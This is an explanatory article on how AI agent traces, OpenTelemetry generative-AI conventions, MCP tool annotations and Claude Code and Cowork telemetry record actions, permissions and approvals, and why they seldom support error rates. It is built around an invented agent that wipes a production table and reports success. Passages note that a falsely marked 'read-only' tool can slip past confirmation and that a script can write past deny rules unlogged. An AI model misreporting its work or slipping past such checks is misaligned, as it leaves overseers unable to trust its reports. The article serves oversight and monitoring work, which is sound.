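# Agent tracing standards and whether logged telemetry can support error rates for AI agents

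## Agent traces and what an error rate needs from them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, click through web pages or call other services until it finishes a task or hits a limit. The software around the model can keep a structured record of these steps, and the record of one run is called a trace. Operators already use traces for everyday purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends them for seeing which tools an agent called, how long each model request took, how much text the model processed and where failures occurred. It is harder to work out from traces how often agents do something harmful that nobody wanted, because that requires details that a debugging log can leave out.

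An invented case illustrates those details. A developer tells a coding agent to clear the database in staging, the test copy of the system, so that the team can load fresh test data. The agent sends a command that deletes every row in the orders table. The command gives the database's address only as a variable, `DATABASE_URL`, which the developer's machine fills in when the command runs. That afternoon the variable holds the address of the database in production, the live system with customers' orders, because the developer spent the morning there investigating a customer's complaint. The command deletes 48,210 live orders, and its log entry records "success: true".

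### From a request to a trace

The model in this story never touches the database. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a request that another program run a command, edit a file, click or call a service. The program that carries out such requests is the harness, which also asks for permission and keeps the logs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives Claude Code, the company's coding agent, as an example of one. Anthropic documents the cycle that Claude Code repeats, and the invented run fits it:

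1. The harness passes the developer's request to the model, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model answers with a tool call: run this delete command in the shell. No database has changed yet.
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules. Here the rules don't settle the matter, so the harness shows the command to the developer, who reads it and clicks yes.
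4. The harness runs the command. The shell swaps the variable for the production address, and the database deletes the rows and returns a count.
5. The harness hands that output back to the model, which can make another call or stop. It stops, with a closing message that the staging database is now empty.

A small job may take two or three passes through this cycle, and a large one may take dozens of tool calls. If the developer had clicked no, the model would have received a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, it would then typically have tried another approach or reported that it couldn't continue. So a full record of a run includes any actions the model requested that never took effect.

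The vocabulary for recording all this is older than agents. The *Traces* page from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for recording what software does, defines a span as a unit of work. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the trace it belongs to. Every span except the outermost also has its parent's identifier, and these parent identifiers link the spans into a tree. Spans carry named fields called attributes. For a program that adds an item to a shopping cart, OpenTelemetry suggests recording the IDs of the user, the item and the cart. An event is a time-stamped record of something that happens at a single moment, and it can be attached to a span or logged separately. For example, a span could record a web page loading, and an event could mark the moment the page starts responding to clicks.

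If two tracing tools record the same step under different names, their records can't be added up. A semantic convention prevents this by standardizing span types and attribute names. For example, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has a span type for running a tool, with the tool's name as a recommended attribute and its arguments and result as optional ones.

With tracing on, Anthropic's harness produces one span for the whole turn, from prompt to final answer. Inside it sits a span for each model request and each tool call, and the tool-call span has children for the permission wait and the execution. With every other setting left alone, the invented run would come out roughly like this:

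| Span | Parent | Some of its attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole turn | none | 31 seconds |
| Model request | Whole turn | model name; 7 seconds; the reply contained a tool call |
| Tool call | Whole turn | tool: Bash (the shell); 20 seconds |
| Permission wait | Tool call | 19 seconds; decision: accept; source: the user |
| Execution | Tool call | 1 second; success: true |
| Model request | Whole turn | model name; 4 seconds; no tool call |

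The table uses real fields from *Monitoring*, Anthropic's reference page for Claude Code's telemetry. It doesn't contain the words "staging" or "production". It also omits the delete command, because the harness adds command text to the span only if someone has turned on a separate setting.

### What "success" means in a log

An OpenTelemetry span has one of three status values. Error means the operation hit an error, such as a server answering a request with an internal failure. Unset, the default, means the operation finished without one. Ok means a developer has explicitly marked the span as error-free. Claude Code's true-or-false success field on the execution span also records whether the operation ran without error. In the invented run, the shell started, the database accepted the login, the statement was valid and the program exited normally, so "success: true" is accurate. The field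 doesn't record whether the result matched the developer's request.

The field can even record a failure when the outcome is better. If the developer's account had lacked permission to delete rows in production, the database would have refused, the span would have shown a failure, and the company would still have its orders. A dashboard of failed tool calls would include that harmless attempt but not the deletion that actually happened. Vendors encourage reliance on such figures. Anthropic suggests that administrators of Cowork, its agent for desktop work, analyse tool results for "success rates" and "error patterns". These figures help find broken tools, but they are close to worthless as a measure of whether the agent did the right thing, and no correction factor can convert one into the other.

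The agent's closing message doesn't help much either. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. In its example, a travel agent's transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of how to operate and maintain agent systems, adds that a run can complete and still have gone wrong, for example because the model invented part of its answer.

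### Consequential errors and the rate

A consequential error is an action that departs from what the user wanted or allowed and causes material harm or loss. An agent that clears the right database with a clumsy command has not made one, because the user wanted that database cleared. An agent that opens the wrong file, notices and closes it has not made one either, because it caused no material harm.

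The definition is close to one that OpenAI has used in testing. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) defines a model mistake as an action that is misaligned with the user's intent and causes some harm to the user or others, from a typo in an email to a large sum sent to the wrong party. Operator is an agent that uses a web browser through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder on the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

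The rate is 13% or 5% depending on where "material" begins, and the definition above puts it nearer to 5%. With only five cases, the uncertainty is wide (a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%), and the figure applies to a model without its safeguards. OpenAI estimates that asking users to confirm important steps cut the risk by about 90%. The unit is a more awkward problem, because the rate counts errors per prompt and one prompt can take many actions. If an average task took 20 actions (an invented figure), five errors in 100 prompts would be five in 2,000 actions, or 0.25%.

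The rate that matters for comparing agents, or one agent over time, is

r = E / N

where E is the number of consequential errors and N the number of actions in which one could have occurred. N takes some judgement. Had the agent in the invented case read nine project files before it sent the delete command, the run would have had ten tool calls. Counting all ten gives one error in ten; counting only the calls that could destroy data gives one in one. File reads are mostly harmless, but a read that pulls a password into a message to an outsider is not, so leaving out every read would also be a mistake. Calls that the harness refused belong in a separate count, because they took no effect and could do no damage.

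E needs care too, because one loss can have several causes. Wang and colleagues quote a formal test from earlier research for finding the step at which a run went wrong. Write a run as σ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₜ, sₜ), a sequence of states s and actions a. Let f(σ) be 1 if the run completes its task and 0 if it fails, and let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i replaced by a normal one. Step i is the anomalous step if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1. Putting the staging address into the delete command would fix the invented run, but so would an earlier step that printed and checked the variable, if the agent had taken one. It is simplest to count only the action that did the damage, once. Another weakness of the test is that somebody must supply f. If they take it from the trace's own success fields, the run that lost the orders gets f(σ) = 1, and the test finds no faulty step.

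### Four facts and two further needs

To put the deletion into E and the right calls into N, an analyst has to know four things about each action.

The analyst needs to compare the intended action with the executed one. The developer wanted staging cleared, but the model requested a delete against whatever address the variable held, and the command deleted production rows. The developer's instruction and the command text are both content, which Anthropic's harness leaves out of its exports by default. Even when both are available, the analyst has to interpret the developer's intent. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a benchmark task about booking a flight, as the test was written, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, yet it reached a better solution for the customer. A strict comparison of instruction and action would have scored that as an error. In long runs,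 the harness summarises older conversation when space runs short, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may be lost. If the developer typed "staging only" at the start, a late model request may no longer contain it.

A trace also needs the permission state, meaning the rules, mode and approvals in force when the harness let the action through. Anthropic describes a six-stage check that runs custom scripts called hooks, then rules that deny, rules that force a question, the session's general mode, rules that allow, and finally a decision function in the surrounding program, which may ask a person. In the invented case the call reached a person, who missed the problem. It might instead have matched a standing rule that allows all database commands, or run in the mode that approves nearly everything without asking. The orders are lost in all three cases, but the remedies differ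 (a clearer prompt, a narrower rule, a stricter mode), and so does the answer to whether the user allowed the action. A log entry of "accept" alone doesn't distinguish these cases. The record can also miss a breach altogether. A rule that denies writing to a folder stops the agent's file tools and the shell commands that the harness can recognise, but a script that the agent runs can still write there with no denial recorded.

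The third fact is the target environment, meaning whether the action reached a test, staging or production system, or somebody else's. It is separate from the environment in which the agent runs. The command and the developer's laptop were the same in the morning and the afternoon, so labels that an operator attaches to the agent's own deployment would have been identical for the harmless delete and the ruinous one.

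Reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo the effect and how much would be lost in doing so, separated OpenAI's eight nuisances from its five worse errors. An analyst can rarely judge it from the command text alone. If the company took a backup ten minutes before the deletion, it loses ten minutes of orders and some staff time, but if its backups stopped working in the spring, the orders are gone for good. An analyst who knows only that the agent ran a delete can say that the action was risky, but not how much harm it did.

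Even a trace with all four facts would not prove that harm occurred. Proving harm takes an outcome record, which is evidence from outside the trace of what the action led to, such as the database's audit log or an incident report. This evidence often arrives after the trace ends. In the invented run, the last span closes after 31 seconds, but the first customer to ask about a missing order may write the next morning.

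The analyst must also know what share of all actions reached the log. Anthropic's telemetry is off until an operator turns it on and chooses where to send it. If the receiving server is unreachable, the agent carries on and the harness by default drops the records without raising an error. The harness sends spans in batches, every five seconds unless the operator changes the interval, and any spans still waiting when somebody kills the process are lost. A developer who sees the agent emptying the wrong table is quite likely to kill it immediately, and may destroy the record of the deletion by doing so. Such losses would remove errors from E faster than they remove ordinary actions from N, so the computed rate would be too low.

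### How to rate a log field

Logs differ a good deal in how they treat each of these facts, and a plain yes or no hides most of the difference. A four-step scale does better:

- Recorded by default: the fact has its own field as soon as tracing is on, with no further setting.
- Recorded if switched on: the field exists, but an operator has to enable it.
- Inferable from content: no field holds the fact, but a reader could work it out from the prompt, the command or the output. The reader may be a person or a judge model, a language model that reads traces and labels them.
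- Absent: the fact is neither in a field nor in the content.

Most of the problems arise in the third step. An inference takes time or money and can be wrong, and the content it starts from is often optional, so a fact that is inferable in principle may be impossible to infer from the logs a company kept. The rating also depends on how the agent phrased its command. If the agent had typed out the production address, the target environment would be inferable for anyone who had enabled command text and knew the company's addresses. Because it used the variable, the target environment of those 48,210 deletions is absent from the trace, whatever settings the operator chose.

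## What the OpenTelemetry conventions specify

OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions cover model calls, agent runs and tool calls. They are the closest thing to a common format for agent traces, although some tracing vendors use a rival set of field names called OpenInference. If the conventions have no field for a fact, each vendor has to invent one or leave the fact out.

OpenTelemetry set up a working group for generative AI in April 2024. According to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from the database vendor Greptime, the group started with model calls and later added agents, tool servers, recorded content and evaluation scores.

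### Requirement levels

OpenTelemetry gives each span attribute a requirement level. The levels are instructions for people who write instrumentation, the code that produces the spans.

- Required: every span of that type must have the attribute.
- Conditionally required: the span must have it whenever a stated condition holds, for example when the operation failed.
- Recommended: the instrumentation should add it by default if the value is readily available, but its author may have a good reason to leave it out.
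- Opt-in: the instrumentation should add it only if the user asks for it.

On the four-step scale, an opt-in attribute counts as recorded only if it is switched on. Attributes at the other three levels count as recorded by default, though a recommended attribute is less certain to be present than a required one.

### Spans for agents and tools

Three span types matter most for agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the creation of an agent (`create_agent`) and a run of one (`invoke_agent`). The execution of a tool has its own type, `execute_tool`. These were their main attributes in April 2026:

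| Level | `create_agent` | `invoke_agent` | `execute_tool` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | operation name, provider name | operation name, provider name | operation name |
| Conditionally required | agent's ID, name, version and description; model requested; error type | the same, plus conversation ID and data source ID | error type |
| Recommended | server address | token counts, model settings, reasons the model stopped | tool's name, type and description; call ID |
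| Opt-in | system instructions | system instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions | arguments, result |

The `create_agent` span is mainly for remote services that host agents, so a coding agent on a developer's laptop may never produce one. The `invoke_agent` span applies both to remote agents and to agents running inside the calling program. Its most useful attributes for an error rate are the agent's name and version, because they let an analyst compute r separately for each release. The span for a single model call also records the exact model that answered. As Greptime points out, a request for `gpt-4o` may reach `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. The provider's name is less dependable, and OpenTelemetry warns that it may differ from the real provider because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format.

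The only attribute always required on a tool span is the operation name, which is set to "execute_tool". A span with only this attribute shows that some tool ran, when it started and how long it took. With the recommended attributes added, the span from the invented deletion would also have the tool's name (Bash), a description such as "runs a shell command" and an identifier for the call. A harmless command that lists the files in a folder would produce the same values, except for the identifier.

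If the agent had called a narrower tool, such as `delete_customer`, an analyst could tell roughly what happened from the name alone. The tool's type is less informative, because its three standard values mostly describe where a tool runs and what it is for. One of them, "datastore", covers both tools that query data and tools that update it, so it doesn't separate reads from writes.

The model's request for a tool has a call identifier in the output messages, and the tool's answer has the same identifier when it goes back to the model. With content recording on, an analyst can use the identifier to compare what the model asked for, what arguments the tool received and what the tool returned. If the requested and received arguments differ, something in between changed the call, perhaps a script that edits commands before they run. In the invented deletion they would match exactly, because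 both contain the unexpanded variable `DATABASE_URL`.

### Prompts, commands and results are opt-in

OpenTelemetry asks instrumentations to leave out instructions, messages and model outputs unless the user turns them on. Its reasons are that the text is often sensitive and large, storage costs money, regulations may apply, and people allowed to see operational data aren't always allowed to see users' data. These are good reasons, but the default leaves out much of what an error analyst needs. A trace includes the prompt in which the developer asked for staging, and the delete command, only if the user has opted in.

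A company that wants the content can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for pre-production systems, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of telemetry. Greptime claims that most production teams end up storing content separately, but offers no figures. The April 2026 text of the conventions did not include a common way to write the reference and marked that part "TODO". An analyst who combines traces from two companies may therefore find that both kept the prompts but reference them differently.

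Stored content may also differ from the original messages, because instrumentations may truncate or filter them. The function that uploads content to separate storage may modify it first, for instance to remove personal data, and the spans then hold the modified version. A filter that removes database addresses along with passwords removes the best clue to which system an action reached.

Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, instrumentations should call the upload function whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so analysts may still have the text of a run whose trace was discarded.

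### What `error.type` covers

The `error.type` attribute holds the class of error with which an operation ended. OpenTelemetry's examples are a timeout, an unknown host, an invalid certificate and the code 500 for an internal server failure. It is the only attribute on the `execute_tool` span that OpenTelemetry marks as stable, so analysts can count on only its name and meaning to stay the same. Like Claude Code's success field, however, it does not record whether the user wanted the action, and the invented deletion would have no `error.type`.

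The `error.type` field can also mark a call as failed when its action succeeded. If the harness stops waiting after two minutes while the database is still deleting rows, the span gets `error.type` "timeout". It has no result, because OpenTelemetry defines the result attribute only for successful calls. The database may well finish the deletion anyway, and the most damaging call in the log is then recorded as a failure with no output.

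OpenTelemetry has no standard way to record a refusal. The only value it predefines for `error.type` is `_OTHER`, a fallback. Otherwise, each instrumentation defines its own values and should document them. If the developer had clicked no, one harness might emit a tool span with a value such as "permission_denied", while another might emit no tool span because no tool ran. Both would conform, but counts of refused calls from the two logs would differ.

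### Why the environment label describes the wrong system

The OpenTelemetry attribute `deployment.environment.name`, with values such as "staging" and "production", describes the program emitting the telemetry, not the systems that program acts on. It is a resource attribute, so an operator typically sets it once in the program's configuration, and it then applies to everything the program emits. The delete command reached production, but on the developer's laptop the label would be "development", or missing. An analyst who kept only the spans labelled "production" would lose the deletion from E, and would keep every action of an agent that runs on a production server and only ever touches test data.

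Two other fields have similar limits. On the model and agent spans, `server.address` is the address of the service that hosts the model or agent, and the tool span doesn't have the attribute. The data source ID on `invoke_agent` identifies material the agent consults, such as a document store or database. According to OpenTelemetry, this ID should be the name the AI system uses for the source rather than the storage system's own name, so an "orders" source could keep the same ID even if someone switches the database behind it.

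Spans from a tool or from the service it contacts can help show which environment the agent reached. OpenTelemetry has older conventions for database calls and web requests, and a tool whose code uses them can add its own spans with the address it contacted. If the request carries the trace's identifier, the service that receives it can add spans too, and these have that service's environment label. A "production" label on an order service's spans would show that the request reached production. In the invented run, however, the shell started an ordinary command-line database client, which normally emits no spans.

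### Tool servers and their annotations

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP lets an agent call tools that a separate program, an MCP server, provides. If the company in the invented case had made its order database available through an MCP server, the agent would have called a tool with a name such as `run_sql` instead of typing commands into a shell.

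By default, the agent and the MCP server produce two unrelated traces. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions connect them by having the client pass its trace identifier to the server, so that the server's span becomes a child of the client's. According to OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, the identifier travels in a metadata field of the MCP message, so the method works for both local and remote servers. The server is one step closer to the database, so its environment label may be the right one. But if the server runs on the developer's laptop and takes the database address from the same `DATABASE_URL`, its label has the same problem as the agent's.

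The MCP spans have fields for the method, the session and the protocol version. OpenTelemetry's *MCP*, the registry page for these attributes, also includes a resource address and gives `postgres://database/customers/schema` as an example. A deletion through `run_sql` would leave this field empty, even though the example looks like a target, because a resource in MCP is data that a client reads and a tool call is a different kind of request.

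MCP spans also complicate N. One tool call can produce both a client span and a server span, and in Greptime's examples both have names like "tools/call query-orders". Counting span names that begin with "execute_tool" misses these spans, and counting names that begin with "tools/call" counts each action twice. The conventions prevent one kind of duplicate by specifying that MCP instrumentation should add its fields to the existing span if another layer already traces the tool call. An analyst comes closest to the right N by counting spans whose operation name is "execute_tool" and excluding server spans.

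MCP has something that the OpenTelemetry conventions lack, a standard vocabulary for how risky a tool is. A server can attach annotations to each tool it offers, and four of them are true-or-false hints:

- `readOnlyHint`: the tool doesn't change anything. The default is false.
- `destructiveHint`: the tool may delete or overwrite things, as opposed to only adding them. The default is true.
- `idempotentHint`: repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. The default is false.
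- `openWorldHint`: the tool deals with outside systems or people, as a web search does. The default is true.

The second and third hints mean something only for tools that aren't read-only.

Under the protocol, a client must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts. The server's author writes them, and the protocol does not check them against the tool's behaviour. A hostile author could mark a tool that deletes data as read-only, and a harness that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then run it. An honest author might add a delete function to an old tool and forget to update the annotation.

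Even accurate hints would not show whether a call can be reversed. They describe a tool, while an error rate needs facts about individual calls, and `run_sql` has the same hints whether it counts the orders or deletes them. Emptying a table is idempotent, because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but the rows are still lost. Because the defaults are cautious, a log that stored only the resulting values would also show "destructive" both for a tool whose author chose that value and for one whose author wrote no annotations.

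The conventions have no attribute for these hints. The one field that might hold them is `gen_ai.tool.definitions`, an opt-in list of the tools available to the model. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry called for each definition to be in its source's format, which could have included annotations. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the later registry page for the generative-AI attributes, instead requires a common schema and advises against filling in its optional properties by default. A hint is recorded only if the schema has a place for it, the harness kept it when preparing the tool list for the model, and the operator enabled the optional properties. It is then recorded on a model or agent span, so the analyst has to match it to the tool call by name.

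### Rating the four facts

The registry page lists 50 current generative-AI attributes. Twelve hold model request settings, such as temperature, and seven concern tools. None records an approval, the system an action reached or whether the action is reversible. The table below splits the comparison of intended and executed action into three rows because the conventions treat the parts differently. The last column assumes that the operator has switched on every option.

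| Fact | Rating | What the trace of the invented deletion would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Action: what the user wanted | Inferable from content (input messages) | The request to clear staging |
| Action: what the model requested | Recorded if switched on (tool arguments) | The delete command with `DATABASE_URL` |
| Action: what took effect | Inferable from content (tool result) | A count of 48,210 rows, with no database named |
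| Permission state | Absent for approvals; refusals inferable from content | Nothing about the developer's click |
| Target environment | Inferable if the command or output names it, otherwise absent | Nothing |
| Reversibility | Absent, though the kind of action is often inferable | A delete, with nothing about backups |

Someone who knows that the staging copy holds about 500 test rows would see the count of 48,210 and suspect that it did not come from staging. The trace doesn't include the size of the staging copy, so a judge model that reads thousands of traces from many companies won't have that information.

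The permission row is the weakest. If the operator records messages, a refused call leaves some evidence, because the rejection message appears in the next model request. An approved call is followed directly by its result, with no record of the approval. The conventions also have no field for the permission rules or the mode in force. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a post on a software company's site, argues more broadly that production systems need authorization records and evidence of approvals, which the specification doesn't yet cover. It attributes the gap to debugging and accountability needing different things from the same data. That fits the attribute list, which is well suited to diagnosing a slow or expensive agent.

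The conventions do include an event for recording a verdict on a run, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which can hold an evaluator's score, label and explanation. The registry's examples of evaluations include "IntentResolution". A judge model or human reviewer could use the event to mark the deletion as an error. But it is for evaluations of the model's response, which in the invented run was a confident message that staging was now empty. OpenTelemetry also leaves the scale to the evaluator, and notes that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. Two companies could both count "fail" labels and get values of E that measure different things.

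### Versions and the 1.36 rule

All of these conventions have the status "Development", which in practice means that names and structures may still change. They have changed in every recent version:

| Version | Main changes to the generative-AI conventions |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | Three attributes for instructions, input and output replace one event per message; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
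| 1.38 | Evaluation event; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | MCP conventions |
| 1.40 | Span for retrieving documents; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Tool's name becomes a mandatory part of the tool span's name; separate `invoke_agent` spans for remote and local agents; span for fixed workflows |
| 1.42 | The generative-AI and MCP conventions move to a repository of their own |

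Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, dates the conventions' move to a new repository to June 2026 and says it lets them develop on their own schedule. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, confirms that the project no longer maintains them there. The old definitions are now deprecated only because they have moved. As of 21 August 2026, the new repository, `semantic-conventions-genai`, had no official release, so the last numbered version is 1.41 and the current one is an unnumbered draft. According to Wang, the draft has operations for planning and for memory, which the old registry lacks. His summary mentions no field for approvals, targets or reversibility, although a summary could easily omit one.

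To protect existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry asks instrumentations that already emit version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep doing so by default. A user who wants the newer fields has to set the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. The agent page gives the cut-off as 1.36 in one line and 1.34 in another.

The rule makes sense for dashboards but makes error rates harder to calculate. An older instrumentation with default settings emits a format that predates everything in the table, including the tool-call details of 1.38 and the evaluation event. Turning on the new format selects the latest version each library supports, so two libraries with the same setting can emit 1.37 and 1.41. A query for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss the spans that still use `gen_ai.system`. A field that remains in the conventions may also no longer appear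 on the same spans. The later text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which splits `invoke_agent` in two, no longer lists the exact model that answered on the span for remote agents.

Greptime considers the core concepts settled and calls building on the specification "a reasonable bet". Wang recommends adopting it while keeping track of versions. Greptime and Wang's employer both have products that use the conventions, but the advice seems right for anyone setting up monitoring. Tracking r over a year is harder. If a library upgrade in June starts to produce spans for tool calls that it used to skip, N rises and the error rate falls even though the agent has not changed. The analyst would need to know which library and version produced each trace, and compare only traces from the same library and version.

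### From the specification to real logs

The specification determines the least and the most that the standard fields of a conforming trace may contain. The minimum is a tool span with an operation name, and the maximum includes the full prompt, command and output. Where a company's logs fall in this range depends on its libraries and settings. OpenTelemetry asks instrumentations to trace tool calls if they can, and encourages developers to add spans by hand for tools that automatic instrumentation doesn't cover. If a developer doesn't add those spans, the calls are missing from N, and nothing in the trace indicates that they are missing.

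Coverage was uneven in 2026. In May, Greptime rated the library for OpenAI's Python toolkit the most mature, with community libraries for several other providers and support for the agent frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI still in progress. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reported that each new framework still took "substantial engineering time". The work involves finding where spans can start and end in the framework, mapping its operations to the conventions, testing the result and keeping up as the framework changes. The project was trying out a team of AI agents on this work, with engineers reviewing their output. The agents check the emitted telemetry with OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool. This check can catch a missing or misnamed field, but it can't establish that a correctly named field holds a true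 value or that a recorded command reached the right database.

Logs can also contain more than the conventions specify, because vendors can add their own attributes. For example, Claude Code has fields for the permission wait, but OpenTelemetry has no attribute for the permission decision or for who made it.

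## What coding and desktop agents log about their own actions

Claude Code exports its records as spans and events. The spans, listed in the earlier table, are a beta feature that must be enabled separately. Events are log records that an operator can collect without spans, and Anthropic treats them as the source for auditing what the agent did. A company that set up logging for its security team may therefore have events but no traces.

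### The deletion as a series of events

In the invented case, four events record the deletion. All four share a `prompt.id`. The two about the command also share a `tool_use_id`, so an analyst can match a decision to its result even when the agent runs several commands at once.

| Event | Fields with default settings | Added by `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` |
|---|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | length of the prompt | nothing relevant |
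| `tool_decision` | tool: Bash; decision: accept; source: the user | the delete command and a description of it |
| `tool_result` | success: true; 1 second; the same source; size of input and output | the delete command again |
| `assistant_response` | length of the closing message | nothing |

If the developer had rejected the call, Claude Code would have emitted a `tool_decision` with the value "reject" and no `tool_result`. An analyst can therefore count refused calls directly, which isn't possible with the OpenTelemetry conventions.

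The description is a short label that the model writes for its own command. In the invented run, it might read "Clear orders table in staging". If the command identifies the database only as `DATABASE_URL`, that label is good evidence that the model meant to act on the right system and that the address was wrong. The operator has to change only one setting to log the description, which is probably the best clue to intent in the event stream.

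Neither event shows how long the developer took to answer. The permission-wait span records that time, 19 seconds in this case, so a company that exports only events loses it. The time is also hard to interpret. Approving a thirty-line script in one second suggests that nobody read it, but a forty-minute wait probably means the developer was away rather than reading the script.

Since version 2.1.268, the tool-call span has also included, by default, a field for the first program in a shell command. The field gives the program's name if it is on a fixed list that includes `git` and `npm`, and "other" if it isn't. This helps a little with choosing N, but `git status`, which changes nothing, and a forced push that overwrites a colleague's work both appear as `git`.

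### When the approval step changes the command

A hook can approve a tool call and change it at the same time. Suppose the company had installed a hook that wraps every delete in a transaction and cancels the delete if it affects more than 1,000 rows. The model requests the plain delete, the hook substitutes the wrapped version, and the orders stay in the database.

Anthropic warns that in such cases the parameters on `tool_decision` may differ from those on `tool_result`. With tool details switched on, the two events directly record what the model requested and what the harness ran. An analyst who read only the decision event would count a deletion in E that never happened, while one who read only the result event would miss that the model had requested an unprotected delete. Neither event names the hook that made the change.

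The comparison covers only the command's text, so it would reveal nothing in the original run, where the shell filled in the address afterwards. Even less is visible when the agent runs a script such as `./reset_db.sh`, because both events contain the script's name but none of its statements. An analyst would need recording at the operating-system level to see what the script did.

### Who or what approved a call

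The `source` field on `tool_decision` has six values, and their meanings depend on whether the session is interactive or programmatic. A session is interactive when a developer uses Claude Code at a terminal, and programmatic when another program starts it through Anthropic's developer toolkit or someone launches it with the `-p` option.

| Value | Interactive session | Programmatic session |
|---|---|---|
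| `config` | Settings, a rule, the mode or an earlier approval decided the call | Settings, a rule or the mode decided the call |
| `hook` | A hook decided | The same |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "don't ask again", on this call only | That choice, and every later call that matches it |
| `user_temporary` | The user approved this call, or file access for the session | That choice, and every later call that matches it |
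| `user_reject` | The user chose no | The user chose no, or a personal deny rule matched |
| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the question | The same, or the user interrupted the turn |

If a developer approves a database command with "don't ask again" and the agent then runs 39 more commands that match the saved rule, an interactive session logs `user_permanent` once and `config` 39 times, while a programmatic session logs `user_permanent` 40 times. The developer made one decision in each case, but a dashboard showing the share of calls that a person approved would give 2.5% for the interactive session and 100% for the programmatic one.

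The `config` value is too broad to be useful on its own. It covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, command-line options, the session's permission mode, earlier approvals in the session and tools that are always safe. Anthropic notes that the event doesn't indicate which of these applied. For example, a deletion allowed by a standing rule and one allowed by a permissive mode would both be logged as "accept, config".

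Claude Code also logs `config` when the permission request itself fails, for example because the input stream closes while the request is pending. Before version 2.1.216, it logged `user_reject` both for these failures and when someone interrupted a programmatic session during a permission request. A team that upgraded from an earlier version could therefore see logged user rejections fall even though its users had not changed their behaviour.

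### Permission modes and automatic checks

Claude Code emits a `permission_mode_changed` event when a session's permission mode changes. The event contains the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger, such as the keyboard shortcut Shift+Tab. If the developer had switched at 14:05 to the mode that skips permission checks, and the deletion came at 14:20, an analyst could infer that the mode was in force at the time. The analyst should sort events by time rather than by Claude Code's sequence numbers, which restart when a developer resumes a session.

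A session that starts in the permissive mode and stays there emits no such event, because nothing changed. A developer who always works without checks therefore leaves less evidence of it than one who switches now and then.

Cowork's logs are better on this point. Anthropic's November 2026 page on monitoring Cowork lists a `permission_mode` field on every `tool_decision`, along with `classifier_verdict`. The verdict comes from a classifier that checks tool calls when the user has chosen "Automatically approve". It has four values:

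- `allow`: the classifier approved the call.
- `block`: the classifier blocked it, or the check failed partway through.
- `no_verdict`: the check ran without a usable answer, so Cowork refused the call.
- `unavailable`: the check couldn't run or finish, so Cowork refused the call.

All four have the source `config`, so without the verdict field an analyst couldn't tell the classifier's approvals from a saved rule's. The `block` count includes some broken checks as well as risky requests.

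These fields are new and require version 3.1623.0 or later of the Claude desktop app. In June 2026, Anthropic's version of the same page listed only the time, sequence number, tool name, decision and source of the decision. Without a call identifier, an analyst could not be sure which decision belonged to which result if the agent ran two shell commands at once.

In September 2026, Claude Code's reference listed neither `permission_mode` nor `classifier_verdict` on the event. By November, Cowork's page referred readers to Claude Code's documentation for the meaning of each verdict, which suggests that Claude Code had added at least the verdict. If the event lacks the permission mode, an operator can record it with a hook. According to *Claude Code Hook Payload Spec*, an independent reference, every hook receives the permission mode, the working directory and the path of the session's transcript.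 A hook that writes these to a file before each tool call, along with the call's `tool_use_id`, lets an analyst match each call to its permission mode.

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, has a more direct record in the `evaluated_permission` field of each tool call. Anthropic defines the value "allow", under the service's automatic policy, to mean that the server judged the call safe to run without the client's approval. The value "ask" means that the server reached no judgement and held the call, and it comes with a reason code.

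Even a complete record of modes would need to include version numbers, because what a mode does can change between releases. According to Anthropic's release notes for 6 November 2026, automatic mode changed for some setups that had telemetry or feature flags off. In those setups, Claude Code asks about or denies calls its server can't check, where it previously fell back on a built-in classifier. With another release three days later, Claude Code stopped asking permission for tool calls that come from mods, which are extensions to Claude Code, even where the user has a rule that requires it to ask. Deny rules still apply, but a rule that requires Claude Code to ask no longer proves that anyone saw a question.

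### What the default settings leave out

Four settings control how much content Claude Code exports, and all four are off by default.

| Setting | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Text of prompts and, unless the operator blocks it, of replies | Commands and their output |
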